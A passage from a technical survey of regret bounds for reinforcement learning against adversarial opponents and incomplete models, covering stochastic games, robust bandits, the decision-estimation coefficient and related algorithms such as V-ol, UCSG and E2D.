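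The other assumption is whether the opponent sees the agent's latest action. Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier methods for robust POMDPs by both assumptions. Four use an opponent who sees the action and can always change its choices, and two use an opponent who chooses once, in advance. Saghafian's method, one of the four, is meant for a model that is unknown but fixed, yet its algorithm solves the version in which the model can change. Its guarantee may be lower than necessary, but it is still valid for the fixed model because an opponent who can change its choices can also keep them the same.

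Bovy and colleagues also translate every robust POMDP into a stochastic game in which both players may have incomplete information. The game's state includes any choices that the opponent can no longer change. For a finite horizon, they prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. The agent therefore has an optimal policy, and it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first. They leave open whether this holds for an infinite horizon with discounting, the case used in Kosoy's definition of learnability.

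Uncertain probabilities also make belief states harder to use, because the formula for updating a belief now includes the opponent's latest choice. An agent that can't see this choice has a set of possible belief states instead of a single one. Dividing the space of beliefs into cells, as in the radio example, therefore works directly only for a POMDP whose probabilities the agent knows.

### Copies of the agent

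Some environments can be described correctly by a finite game, but every such game omits something that affects which action is best. Suppose the agent and an exact copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. In a game where the opponent controls the copy's choice, defecting guarantees at least 0.25 and cooperating guarantees only 0, so the agent defects. But a deterministic copy in the same situation always makes the same choice as the agent, so cooperating would have earned 0.75.

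In this case, a better model is easy to find. An MDP with one state, in which cooperating gives a reward of 0.75 and defecting gives 0.25, describes the environment correctly, and the agent could learn it by trying both actions. This no longer works if the agent sees a red light while its copy sees a blue one. The reward then depends on what the agent would have done had it seen blue, but in a stochastic game, what happens next can depend only on the current state and the actions the players actually take.

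The game's state could record what the agent did the last time it saw blue, but that record stays accurate only if the agent still behaves the same way. A learning agent's response can depend on its whole history. There are infinitely many possible histories, so in general no finite table can list what the copy would do after each one.

Other agents cause problems even if they aren't copies, because they remember. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if nothing can erase their memory, the environment is irreversible. For example, a partner who never cooperates again after a single betrayal is a trap. Kosoy says that if their memory can be erased, conventional learning theory fails in other ways.

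Letting the opponent choose the other agent's behaviour avoids a false model of that agent, but the guarantee is then only as strong as it would be against an enemy. This is appropriate in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and Kosoy noted in 2018 that incomplete models lead to Nash equilibria there. She said it was unknown what they lead to in more general games, where both players may gain from cooperation.

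## Proving regret bounds when the game is unknown

An agent that knows a stochastic game's transition probabilities and rewards can compute the value it can guarantee by value iteration. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn while it plays, and the opponent's actions determine how much of the game the agent sees. For example, if a door has stood open for a thousand episodes, the agent can't tell whether the opponent is unable to lock it or just hasn't done so yet. Regret bounds are still possible, but they depend heavily on the benchmark.

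### Two benchmarks

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. In an example from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), the opponent plays rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second. An agent that picks its moves at random with equal probability scores about 500. No policy can guarantee more, so 500 is the minimax value. But an agent that always plays paper scores 750.

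Let πₖ and νₖ be the policies that the agent and the opponent use in episode k, let V(π, ν) be the agent's expected total reward in an episode, and let V* be the minimax value. Over K episodes, the two kinds of regret are

minimax regret = Σₖ [V* − V(πₖ, νₖ)]

best-response regret = max over π of Σₖ [V(π, νₖ) − V(πₖ, νₖ)].

Best-response regret compares the agent with the best single policy in hindsight, given what the opponent did. It is never smaller than minimax regret, because the candidate policies include the one that guarantees V*. In the example, the agent that moves at random has a minimax regret of 0 and a best-response regret of 250.

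Guarantees for incomplete models use the minimax benchmark, so an agent could keep touching a hot stove in good weather without violating its guarantee. Low best-response regret would rule that out. Standard algorithms achieve it in games with a single state, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it becomes harder to achieve when actions also affect the next state.

### Why competing with the best response is hard

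*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that achieving low best-response regret can take exponentially many episodes if the agent doesn't see the opponent's actions. The proof uses another combination lock, whose combination is a fixed string of H bits, one for each step of an episode. At each step, the agent sees a label, 0 or 1, and one of the two means that it is on the right path. The opponent redraws the right labels at random before every episode. If the step's bit is 0, the agent should take the action with the same number as the label it sees, and if the bit is 1, it should take the other action.

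This rule is the best policy in every episode, whichever labels the opponent has drawn. But the labels look like coin tosses whatever the agent does, so it learns only from the reward at the end. It receives 1 with probability ½ if it followed the rule throughout and with probability ½ − ε otherwise. Finding the rule is therefore as hard as finding the best of 2ᴴ slot machines, and the regret is at least of order

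min( √(2ᴴ·K), K ).

With twenty steps per episode, regret can grow in proportion to K for roughly the first million episodes, and with forty steps for roughly the first trillion. The opponent needs only four actions at each step, one for each way of assigning next labels to the agent's two actions. More memory or computing power doesn't help the agent.

The same game is trivial when regret is measured against the minimax value. The opponent could always steer the agent to the worse outcome, so V* is ½ − ε, and every policy earns at least that much.

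Liu, Wang and Jin prove that even when the agent sees the opponent's actions, regret against the best memoryless policy can be of order min(K, 2ᴴ). This can happen in a game with only a few states and an opponent that never changes its policy. The opponent's policy may depend on the history, so it can imitate any POMDP. After each of the agent's actions, the opponent computes the probability of each observation in the POMDP, samples one accordingly and plays it as its move. The agent sees every move but faces the same problem as in the POMDP. Learning to exploit an arbitrary opponent is therefore at least as hard as learning an arbitrary POMDP, including the original combination lock.

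An opponent without memory can cause a similar problem by picking one of H policies at random before each episode. This lets it imitate a mixture of MDPs, and the lower bound becomes min(K, 2ᴴ)/H.

### Learning the minimax value without seeing the opponent

Tian and colleagues also give an algorithm with low minimax regret, called V-ol. Suppose there are S states at each step and A actions for the agent, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps one value V(s) for each state s at each step, plus a running loss for each of the agent's actions there. It works as follows:

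1. Set every V(s) to H, the highest possible total reward, and give all actions equal probability.
2. In state s, draw an action from the current probabilities, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Move V(s) part of the way towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus. The bonus shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of visits to s.
4. Divide the shortfall H − r − V(s′) by the probability of the chosen action, plus a small constant. Average the result into that action's running loss and let the losses of the other actions decay.
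5. Make each action's probability in s proportional to the exponential of minus its running loss, multiplied by a learning rate. Go back to step 2.

The division in step 4 corrects for rarely chosen actions. If the agent takes an action one time in ten, each loss it observes from that action counts about ten times as much, which makes up for the nine times it learned nothing about the action.

Steps 4 and 5 are a bandit algorithm for payoffs that an opponent controls, run separately in each state. It does nearly as well as the best fixed mixture of actions against whatever the opponent did in that state. The best fixed mixture does at least as well as the minimax mixture. With the bonus added, V(s) therefore stays above the state's minimax value with high probability. The agent's regret can then be no larger than the total gap between the values at the start of each episode and the rewards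 it goes on to earn, and the proof bounds this gap by

√(G·H⁵·S·A·K) + K·H/G + H²·S,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The parameter G sets how quickly the algorithm forgets. On the t-th visit to a state, the new sample gets the weight (GH+1)/(GH+t). Forgetting makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first term, while old data about an opponent who has since changed its policy cause the second. An earlier algorithm for self-play, where both players run the same program, used G = 1. The second term is then K·H, the most that any agent could lose. Once K is at least H³·S·A, the best choice of G gives a regret of order

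H²·(S·A)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) + H²·S.

With 10 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, and the constants and logarithms set to 1, this bound falls below the trivial value K·H after about 800,000 episodes. It falls to 1% of the maximum reward after about 800 billion episodes.

The bound doesn't depend on B, the number of the opponent's actions, because the opponent affects the agent only through r and s′, and the algorithm treats both as arbitrary. A method that estimates a value for every combination of state, agent's action and opponent's action needs B times as many estimates, and it can update them only if the agent observes the opponent's action. Five other players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the bound of Tian and colleagues is the same as for a single opponent, even if all five conspire against the agent.

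### The same theorem for incomplete models

Kosoy regards this result as a regret bound for incomplete MDPs, where the opponent's hidden action is its choice from a credal set. Each game with the given S, A and H is one hypothesis, and the game's minimax value is the most an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis. The same algorithm has vanishing average regret on every such game, so the class of hypotheses is learnable when time is divided into episodes.

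The missing factor B matters for this reading because a credal set can have a huge number of corners, each of which is an action for the opponent. The agent doesn't need to know the credal sets in advance or learn them later, and it could not learn them, because the opponent may never use some of its options.

Kosoy also describes a simpler way to learn a finite list of N incomplete models in episodes. For each model, the agent computes the policy with the highest guarantee. It then uses a standard bandit algorithm to choose one of these N policies for each episode. The policy for a true model earns at least its guarantee in every episode, whatever the opponent does, so the regret is at most of order H·√(N·K), up to logarithmic factors. This works for any kind of incomplete model, but N can be extremely large. Tian and colleagues' bound covers infinitely many games and depends only on the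 size of the games.

### A benchmark between the two

V-ol can do better than its guarantee when the opponent plays badly. The values V(s) then stay well above the minimax value, and the proof still shows that the agent collects nearly as much reward as these values predict. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger benchmark, the empirical minimax value, which captures part of this advantage. It is the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the policies it used there in some episode.

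In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent used only rock and paper. An agent that plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third scores ⅔ of a point on average against either move, and no mixture can guarantee more. The empirical benchmark is therefore 667 points, between the minimax value of 500 and the best response's 750. If the opponent had played scissors even once, the empirical benchmark would have fallen to 500.

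If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical benchmark equals the value of the best response to that policy. For example, if the opponent is the weather and it follows the same probabilities in every episode, an agent that keeps touching the hot stove will have growing regret. But a single episode of the worst possible weather can lower the benchmark back to the minimax value.

The algorithm for this benchmark divides the visits to each state into longer and longer epochs and restarts the bandit algorithm at the beginning of each one. It also watches for changes in the opponent's behaviour. Its regret is of order

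min( √K + (C·K)^(1/3), √(L·K) ),

leaving out other factors, where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary and L is the number of times it switches. The agent doesn't need to know either number. Over a million episodes, this expression is about 1,000 for an opponent who never changes, at most about 3,200 for one who switches ten times and about 11,000 in the worst case.

The worst case still grows like K^(2/3) because averages react slowly. Suppose a state causes no loss in the first 990,000 visits and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. Its average loss rises to only 0.01 by the end. Over those last 10,000 visits, the averages used by earlier steps add up to less than 100, although the true loss is 10,000. Forgetting old visits faster reduces the delay but makes the averages noisier. If the agent averages over about W recent visits, the delay contributes about W and the noise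 about K/√W, and the two balance when W is about K^(2/3).

The same four researchers removed this obstacle in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first algorithm whose regret grows only like √K against every opponent, again measured against the empirical minimax value. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables, each predicting the future loss from every state, and learns a separate policy for each table. After each episode, it updates the weights of the tables and their policies together. When choosing an action, it can mix the policies differently in each state, so that local predictions stay consistent with the loss of the whole episode.

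With S states at each step, the regret is of order H^(5/2)·S·√(A·K). In the example with 10 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this reaches 1% of the maximum after about 80 billion episodes, a tenth as many as with the bound of Tian and colleagues. However, the list can contain up to (H·K+1)^(H·S) tables, or about 10^1,460 for a million episodes. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate is an open problem. No algorithm can do better than √K, because every MDP is a game in which the opponent has only one action.

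Appel and Kosoy's 2025 bound for tabular robust reinforcement learning also grows like √K, but in their games the opponent sees the agent's current action before moving. This lowers the minimax value, so their benchmark is easier to reach.

### One long run without resets

In a single long run, an opponent may be able to trap the agent by locking it into a bad state. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) replaces the usual assumption that there are no traps with the assumption that, whatever policy the opponent follows, the agent has some way to get from any state to any other within D steps on average.

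Suppose the only way between two rooms is the jammed door from the earlier example. If each attempt opens it with a probability of at least 0.5, the agent needs at most two attempts on average, so the condition holds. If the lowest probability were 0, the opponent could keep the door shut forever and the condition would fail. Past experience can't confirm the condition, because the condition also covers things the opponent could do but hasn't done. Confirming it requires knowing something about the environment, such as that the door has no lock.

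Their algorithm, UCSG, extends UCRL2 to games. The agent sees the opponent's actions, so it can keep UCRL2's counts for each combination of state and joint action. Among the games that fit these counts, it picks the one with the highest long-run minimax value, up to a small error, and follows its own best policy for that game. After T steps, its regret against the true game's long-run minimax value is of order

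(D·S²·A·B·T²)^(1/3)

up to logarithmic factors, where S is now the total number of states.

The exponent comes from cutting the run into imaginary episodes of h steps. Each cut changes the total by about D, because the agent could have spent about D steps reaching a better state. Over the whole run, these changes add up to T·D/h. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities contribute about S·√(h·A·B·T), and choosing h to balance the two terms gives the bound.

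Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of order D³·S⁵·A·B + D·S·√(A·B·T) if the average travel time between any two states is at most D whatever both players do. This stronger condition rules out any game in which the agent can choose to stay where it is. It is needed because the real opponent may behave very differently from the one the agent planned for, which could make the difference in long-run reward between two starting states very large.

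Even where the stronger condition holds, the bound with √T takes a long time to become the smaller one. With 10 states, 10 actions for each player, D = 20, and the constants and logarithms set to 1, it is larger for roughly the first 67 trillion steps. The known lower bound, of order √(D·S·A·T), comes from ordinary MDPs, so it doesn't show how much harder an opponent makes the problem.

An agent can also sample a game instead of choosing the most favourable one. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) takes a Bayesian approach to the same setting as UCSG, with a simpler algorithm and proof. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) covers the episodic version. Before each episode, the agent draws a game from its current beliefs, computes an equilibrium and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

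The proof works against any opponent. Given the data so far, the sampled game and the true game have the same probability distribution, so their minimax values are equal on average. In the sampled game, the equilibrium opponent minimizes the reward of the agent's policy, so replacing it with the real opponent cannot lower that reward. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected difference between the agent's reward in the sampled game and in the true game, with the agent and the real opponent playing the same policies in both. This difference comes only from errors in the agent's model of the game.

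### What restrictions on the opponent buy

If the agent sees the opponent's actions in an episodic game, it can estimate the game's table directly. Tian and colleagues analyse an algorithm that does this and solves a small one-step game before each move. Its minimax regret is of order √(H⁵·S·A·B·K), plus a term that doesn't grow with K. This bound grows more slowly with K than V-ol's, but it includes the factor B, which V-ol's does not. In the example with five other players and 100,000 joint actions, an agent that ignores the other players' actions and runs V-ol has the better bound for about the first 8 × 10²⁰ episodes.

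The 2026 paper with the √K bound describes low best-response regret as well established when actions are visible. This can't be right in general, since Liu, Wang and Jin's lower bound applies to that case. The standard results for visible actions concern the minimax value.

Liu, Wang and Jin get low best-response regret if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. The agent can then estimate what any other policy would have earned and gradually shift probability towards the policies that would have done well. Its regret relative to the best memoryless policy is of order √(H⁴·S²·A·B·K), even if the opponent's policies depend on the history. But the algorithm has to keep a weight for every memoryless policy. With 10 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰⁰ deterministic ones.

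If the benchmark also includes policies with memory, the opponent must use only a limited number of different policies, n. The agent doesn't need to know them in advance. The best policy in hindsight is always a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has used, so the agent only has to consider responses to such mixtures. The regret is of order

√( (S²·A·B·H² + n·S·A·B·H + n²)·H²·K ).

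Average regret still vanishes if n keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than √K.

Without a limit on n, revealing the policies isn't enough. Suppose there is one state, each player has two actions, and the agent earns 1 only if it matches the opponent's last action. Before each episode, the opponent fixes all its actions by coin tosses. Any agent matches the last action half the time on average, so it earns about 500 over a thousand episodes. But if each episode has twenty steps, almost every episode has a different sequence of first nineteen actions. A policy chosen in hindsight can use that sequence to look up the last action, and so earn nearly 1,000. The regret is of order min(K, 2ᴴ), but it comes from comparing the agent with a policy that has memorised random actions, so it is little evidence that the agent learned badly.

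Computation remains a problem even when the agent knows the game, the opponent reveals its policies and picks them at random from a short, known list, and the benchmark includes only memoryless policies. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that in this setting no polynomial-time algorithm has regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows no faster than K^(1−c) for some constant c > 0, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

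Another restriction limits the opponent's memory. If an opponent's next move depends only on the last m rounds of a repeated game, those rounds can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) gives an algorithm that needs to know only an upper limit M on m. Its regret is of order M·√(A^(3m+3)·B^(3m)·T). With two actions for each player (A = B = 2), m = 3 and M = 20, this is about 29,000·√T, compared with about 740,000·√T for an agent that always plans for a memory of twenty rounds. The paper also shows that exponential growth in m is unavoidable.

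The opponent may also control only part of the environment. Lim, Xu and Mannor study robust MDPs in which some state-action pairs have fixed probabilities and an opponent controls the rest. Wei and colleagues describe Lim, Xu and Mannor's algorithm as trying to learn which pairs have fixed probabilities. For those pairs, the agent can plan with the average outcome instead of the worst one, which improves its guarantee. In the fully adversarial case, however, the agent is given the worst-case transitions and rewards, which UCSG has to learn.

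### Matching a setting to a bound

In the table, S is the number of states at each step for episodic games and the total number of states for other games. Upper bounds omit constants, logarithms and, in episodic games, terms that don't grow with K. Each lower bound holds for some game and opponent of the kind described, even if the learner has unlimited computing power.

| Setting | Benchmark | Regret | Computing cost |
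|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, actions unseen | Best response | At least min(√(2ᴴ·K), K) | Any |
| Episodes, actions unseen | Minimax value | H²·(S·A)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) | Polynomial |
| Episodes, actions unseen | Empirical minimax value | min(√K + (C·K)^(1/3), √(L·K)), other factors omitted | Polynomial |
| Episodes, actions unseen | Empirical minimax value | H^(5/2)·S·√(A·K) | Exponential in H·S |
| Episodes, actions seen | Minimax value | √(H⁵·S·A·B·K) | Polynomial |
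| Episodes, actions seen | Best memoryless policy | At least min(K, 2ᴴ) | Any |
| Episodes, policies revealed afterwards | Best memoryless policy | √(H⁴·S²·A·B·K) | Exponential in H·S |
| Episodes, n policies, revealed afterwards | Best policy of any kind | √((S²·A·B·H² + n·S·A·B·H + n²)·H²·K) | Exponential in n |
| Episodes, up to 2ᴴ policies, revealed afterwards | Best policy of any kind | At least min(K, 2ᴴ) | Any |
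| One run, actions seen, agent can reach every state despite the opponent | Long-run minimax value | (D·S²·A·B·T²)^(1/3) | Value iteration in each phase |
| One run, actions seen, travel times at most D under all policies | Long-run minimax value | D³·S⁵·A·B + D·S·√(A·B·T) | Value iteration in each phase |
| Repeated game, actions seen, opponent remembers m ≤ M rounds | Best response | M·√(A^(3m+3)·B^(3m)·T) | Exponential in m |

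For example, a radio transmitter that shares a channel with others it can't observe belongs in one of the first four rows if its work divides into separate episodes. If it runs continuously, none of the rows applies, because UCSG has to count the other transmitters' actions and the algorithms for unseen actions need a restart after every H steps. Kosoy's definition of learnability for incomplete models describes this missing case, a single long run against an opponent whose choices the agent never sees.

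## Testing which classes of incomplete models can be learned

Each regret bound for unknown games covers one kind of game, with its own algorithm and proof. A general test would show, for any class of incomplete models, whether an agent can learn it and how fast. Such a test is easiest to develop for problems without states, in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

### Two arms with unknown credal sets

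In a multi-armed bandit, the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, in each round and receives a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. After the agent picks an arm, the opponent picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution. Later papers call this a robust bandit.

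Suppose the opponent can set the mean reward of the first arm between 0.4 and 0.9, and of the second between 0.5 and 0.6. The first arm guarantees 0.4 and the second guarantees 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round. An agent that doesn't know these ranges starts with the first arm, and the opponent sets its mean to 0.9. After 1,000 rounds the agent has about 900 points, about 400 more than the benchmark, so its regret is negative. If the mean then drops to 0.4, each further round on the first arm adds 0.1 to the regret. The agent could play that arm for about another 4,000 rounds before its total fell below the benchmark.

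The agent therefore doesn't have to find out in advance how low the first arm's mean can go. It needs that information only if the mean drops, which is also the only case where the rewards provide it. With rewards of 0 or 1, telling a mean of 0.4 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 100 rounds, so the agent loses about 10 points before it detects the drop.

A standard bandit algorithm for payoffs that an opponent controls is enough when there are only a few arms, as it was for a short list of incomplete models. Its regret with A arms over T rounds is of order √(A·T), up to logarithmic factors. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 141 points, or 0.014 per round. But the bound is useless if the arms form a continuous range, such as all doses of a drug. The agent then needs hypotheses that connect the arms, so that it can infer from some arms what others can do.

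### Linear hypothesis classes

Kosoy's hypotheses connect the arms by linear equations. The agent sees an outcome, which can contain more information than the reward. For each arm, a hypothesis fixes some linear combinations of the expected outcome's components and lets the opponent choose the rest.

In one of her examples, slightly simplified here, a city sets the traffic lights at two crossings. Residents drive either to the beach through the first crossing or to the cinema through the second, and through traffic passes both. The city does not know the expected numbers of residents' trips and through trips. Each hypothesis fixes these numbers but leaves open how the residents divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

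Suppose both lights repeat every minute. In the worst case, all residents choose the crossing where their red light is longer, so the best setting makes their red lights equally long at both crossings. If residents and through traffic make the same number of trips, the total waiting time is lowest when residents have 40 seconds of red and through traffic has 20. The agent has to learn the ratio of the two kinds of trips, but it does not have to predict where the residents will go.

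For linear classes, Kosoy proves a regret bound of order

R · d² · w^(5/6) · √T / σ,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T. Here d is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and w is the number of equations. The number of arms doesn't appear. R works roughly like a condition number: the larger it is, the more the geometry can magnify errors in the observed averages.

The last parameter, σ, is the sine of the smallest angle at which the equations cut the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible expected outcomes form a disc of radius 1, a hypothesis confines them to a horizontal line at height h, and the reward is the horizontal position. The opponent then picks the left end of the line, where the reward is −√(1−h²), and σ is √(1−h²). Raising the line from 0 to 0.009 changes the guarantee by only 0.00004, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes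 the guarantee by 0.096. So when the line barely cuts the disc, σ is small and a slight error in the hypothesis causes a large error in the guarantee.

The algorithm, IUCB, works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and its best arm.
3. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average clearly contradicts some remaining hypothesis.
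4. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from fitting the average. Go back to step 2.

IUCB is optimistic in the same way as UCRL2, so the agent's reward is at least about the true benchmark as long as the average outcome fits the hypothesis from step 2. While it fits, the agent has no reason to try other arms, just as it had no reason to leave the first arm while that arm yielded 0.9. Each return to step 2 shrinks the set of hypotheses considerably, so the agent can return only about d² times, up to logarithmic factors.

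Kosoy's lower bounds show that the regret bound must depend on d, R and σ. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, so regret must grow at least like d·√T. Any bound that grows like √T must also grow at least about as fast as the square root of 1/σ and the cube root of R.

The proof for σ also shows that learning can become extremely slow with a continuum of arms if the hypotheses use inequalities instead of equations. In the proof's example, the arms are the points of a sphere in D dimensions, and the credal sets become half-spaces intersected with a ball as σ goes to 0. Regret then grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21 and T^0.98 for D = 101. Ranges like those in the two-arm example are also inequalities, but they are harmless when there are only two arms.

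### Trading reward for information

For ordinary models, a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient determines almost exactly how much regret a learner must incur on a class of models (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*). The idea is that losing reward in a round is acceptable if the agent learns something from it, so a class is hard only if the agent sometimes has to lose reward without learning much.

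Let M̄ be a reference model, the agent's current best estimate, and let p(a) be the probability with which it picks arm a. An opponent then picks the true model M from the class, but it must pick one that this choice of p would hardly distinguish from M̄. In the version from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, the coefficient is

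min over p of max over M of [ V(M) − Σ p(a)·f_M(a) ], where Σ p(a)·D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ≤ ε².

Here f_M(a) is the expected reward of arm a under M, and V(M) is the highest such reward. D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, defined by D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)·ν(o)), with the sum over all outcomes o. Over T rounds, the agent can detect an average squared distance of about 1/T, so the total regret is approximately T times the coefficient with ε set to about 1/√T.

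For example, suppose one arm wins half the time and the other wins with probability ½ + x, where x is unknown and can be negative. Under the reference model, both arms win half the time. For the second arm, the squared distance between winning with probability ½ and with probability ½ + x is about x²/2, so an agent that plays it with probability p can't detect an |x| smaller than about ε·√(2/p). The agent loses (1−p)·x if the second arm is better and p·|x| if it is worse. The best choice is p = ½, which leaves differences of up to 2ε undetected and loses ε per round. The coefficient is therefore about ε, and the regret is about √T.

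### The coefficient for incomplete models

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, adapt the coefficient to incomplete models by changing it in three ways.

Appel and Kosoy first change how distance is measured. An incomplete model can be true without resembling the reference model, as long as it allows what the reference predicts, so they use the distance from M̄(a) to the nearest distribution in the credal set M(a), written D(M̄(a) → M(a)). In the two-arm example, a reference under which the first arm always has a mean of 0.9 can have distance 0 from the true model, even though the true model also allows 0.4.

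They also evaluate the agent's reward under the reference model instead of the worst case under M. The benchmark in the example is 0.5, so the loss from playing the first arm is 0.5 − 0.9, or −0.4. Under this formula, the agent has no reason to explore while the arm gives a high reward.

The third change softens the cutoff at ε². In the original definition, a model slightly too far from the reference doesn't count at all. Appel and Kosoy instead let the opponent give each model a weight μ(M), with weights that add up to at most 1. The coefficient becomes

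min over p of max over μ of Σ μ(M)·p(a)·[ V(M) − f_M̄(a) ],

where Σ μ(M)·p(a)·D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε²,

and both sums run over all models and arms. If a model's average squared distance is 2ε², the opponent can give it a weight of ½, so half of its loss counts. Let dec(ε) be the value of this formula for the worst possible reference model.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, called E2D (Estimations to Decisions), gets a new reference model from an estimator in each round. It finds the p that minimises the coefficient for that reference and draws an arm from p. It also drops any model whose total distance from the references has grown too large. Its regret is at most

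2T·dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2T·δ,

where β limits the total squared distance between the references and any true model, α limits how far the references overstate the reward, and δ is the chance that these limits fail. For ordinary models, accurate predictions can't overstate the reward by much, but for incomplete models they can. Suppose an arm pays at least 0.7 under the true model and in fact pays 0.8, while the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the model perfectly but is too optimistic.

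The estimator is a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting theorem, with one gambler for each model. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic gambler, who profits when the predictions overstate the reward. For N models, β is then at most ln(2N/δ) and α is at most about √T·(1.7 + √(2·ln(1/δ))). With a thousand models, a million rounds, δ = 0.001 and dec(ε) = ε, the whole bound is about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. For infinite classes, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension times ln T replaces ln N, up to constants.

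### What the coefficient settles

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^q on every model in it, for some q below 1. They prove two results about this:

- If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and there is an estimator whose α and β grow no faster than some power of T below 1, then E2D learns the class.
- If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm learns the class.

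The coefficient doesn't determine the exact rate. The table shows the exponents that follow from the upper and lower bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and the estimation term.

| dec(ε) shrinks like | Regret of E2D at most | Regret of any algorithm at least |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^0.5 | no bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^0.75 | T^0.5 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^0.83 | T^0.75 |
| ε^(1/10) | T^0.95 | T^0.94 |

For ordinary models, Foster, Golowich and Han's upper and lower bounds nearly match. For incomplete models, the bounds are furthest apart for the classes that are easiest to learn, which are also of most practical interest.

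The two results leave some classes undecided. An infinite class might have a small coefficient but no good estimator, and a coefficient could shrink quickly at some scales and slowly at others. "Learnable" is also stricter here than in Kosoy's 2018 definition, which requires only that average regret vanish. For example, if dec(ε) = 1/ln(1/ε), the coefficient shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so the class isn't learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense. With a good estimator, E2D's average regret still goes to 0, but extremely slowly. With β = 1, the main term of the bound is still about 0.14 per round after a trillion rounds.

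### Linear bandits and robust MDPs

For robust linear bandits with finitely many arms and outcomes, Appel and Kosoy show that the coefficient is at most of order (1/σ + 1)·R·√(w·d)·ε, up to a logarithm, and that β is of order d·ln T. Putting these into the bound for E2D gives a regret of order

(1/σ + 1) · R · d · √(w·T).

The earlier bound had d² in place of d. The new one grows linearly with d, like the lower bound.

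In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses and on an unknown parameter of the patient. The chance of symptom C, given each combination of A and B, depends on them too. Nobody can predict symptom B. Her results give σ = 1 and R ≤ 12, with d = 10 and w = 5. With unspecified constants and logarithms set to 1 and R = 12, the new bound falls below the trivial value T after 288,000 months, or 24,000 years, and the earlier bound takes a hundred times as long. The problem is therefore learnable, but the guarantee takes effect far too late to help an individual patient.

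The second application is episodic robust MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where T now counts episodes. A whole policy for the episode plays the role of an arm, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards is the outcome. Appel and Kosoy get a regret of order

H · √(S³·A·T)

if the total reward in an episode is suitably bounded by 1. On the same scale, the bound of Tian and colleagues is of order H·(S·A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The new bound becomes the smaller one after about S⁷·A episodes, which is 100 million for ten states and ten actions. With 20 steps per episode, it reaches an average regret of 0.01 after 40 billion episodes, compared with 800 billion for the older bound.

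The class of all robust MDPs has infinitely many dimensions, so the general estimator doesn't give a useful β. Appel and Kosoy solve this by replacing each robust MDP with a simpler one. For each state and step, the simpler model has one recommended action and a single inequality for that action: the expected reward plus the expected value of some function of the next state is at least a certain number. It puts no constraints on the results of other actions. For the jammed door, the recommended action would be to try the door, and the inequality would be that the door opens at least half the time when tried. If the original model is true, so is the simpler one, and an agent with low regret on the simpler model also has low regret on the original. For these simpler models, β is of order H·S² and a modified coefficient is of order ε·√(H·S·A), up to logarithms, which gives the bound above.

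### Learning in polynomial time

None of these bounds limits computing time. In every round, E2D has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole class of models. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't see the opponent's choices can achieve regret that grows like √T for robust MDPs.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, for one kind of linear class. In this kind of class, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome.

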